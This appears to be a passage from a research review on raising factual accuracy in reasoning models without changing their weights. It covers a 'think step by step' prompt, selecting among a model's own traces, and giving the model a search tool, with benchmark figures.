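Some remedies do not change the model's weights. The simplest is to tell a reasoning model to "think step by step", although it is meant to do so already. Ma and Hewitt found that this phrase raised accuracy on TriviaQA and Natural Questions by an average of 0.8 points across four models. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 57.0% to 58.1% on Natural Questions. The phrase lowered accuracy on mathematics in three of the four models, which suggests that the models' training had left more room for improvement on recall.

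Gekhman and colleagues estimated how much accuracy Gemini 2.5 Flash would gain from choosing among its own traces, but did not build a system that does this. Using the 100 traces they already had for each question, they calculated the expected accuracy if the model used only certain kinds.

| Traces used | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
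| Those that state only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Most of the gain on SimpleQA Verified came from selecting traces that stated any facts, which a program could check without looking anything up. Requiring the facts to be correct added only 1.1 points there and 1.4 on EntityQuestions. On SimpleQA Verified, accuracy was 15 points higher for traces without false facts than for traces with them. Selection compares traces for the same question, so its much smaller gain from correct facts suggests that most of the 15-point difference arose because false facts were more common on harder questions, rather than because the false facts caused wrong answers.

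Checking the facts also required a model with web search. A system with that tool could simply search for the answer.

### Adding a search tool

In Zhao and colleagues' BrowseComp-Plus test, longer thinking led GPT-5 mini to give fewer false answers when it could search, but more when it could not. With search, the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 29% to 13%. Answering fewer questions cannot explain this improvement, because the share of questions it answered rose from about 58% to 61%.

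We would expect this contrast if missing information is the main obstacle. A model that can search can use extra thinking to find evidence and test its guesses against it, while a model working from memory can check its guesses only against its own statements.
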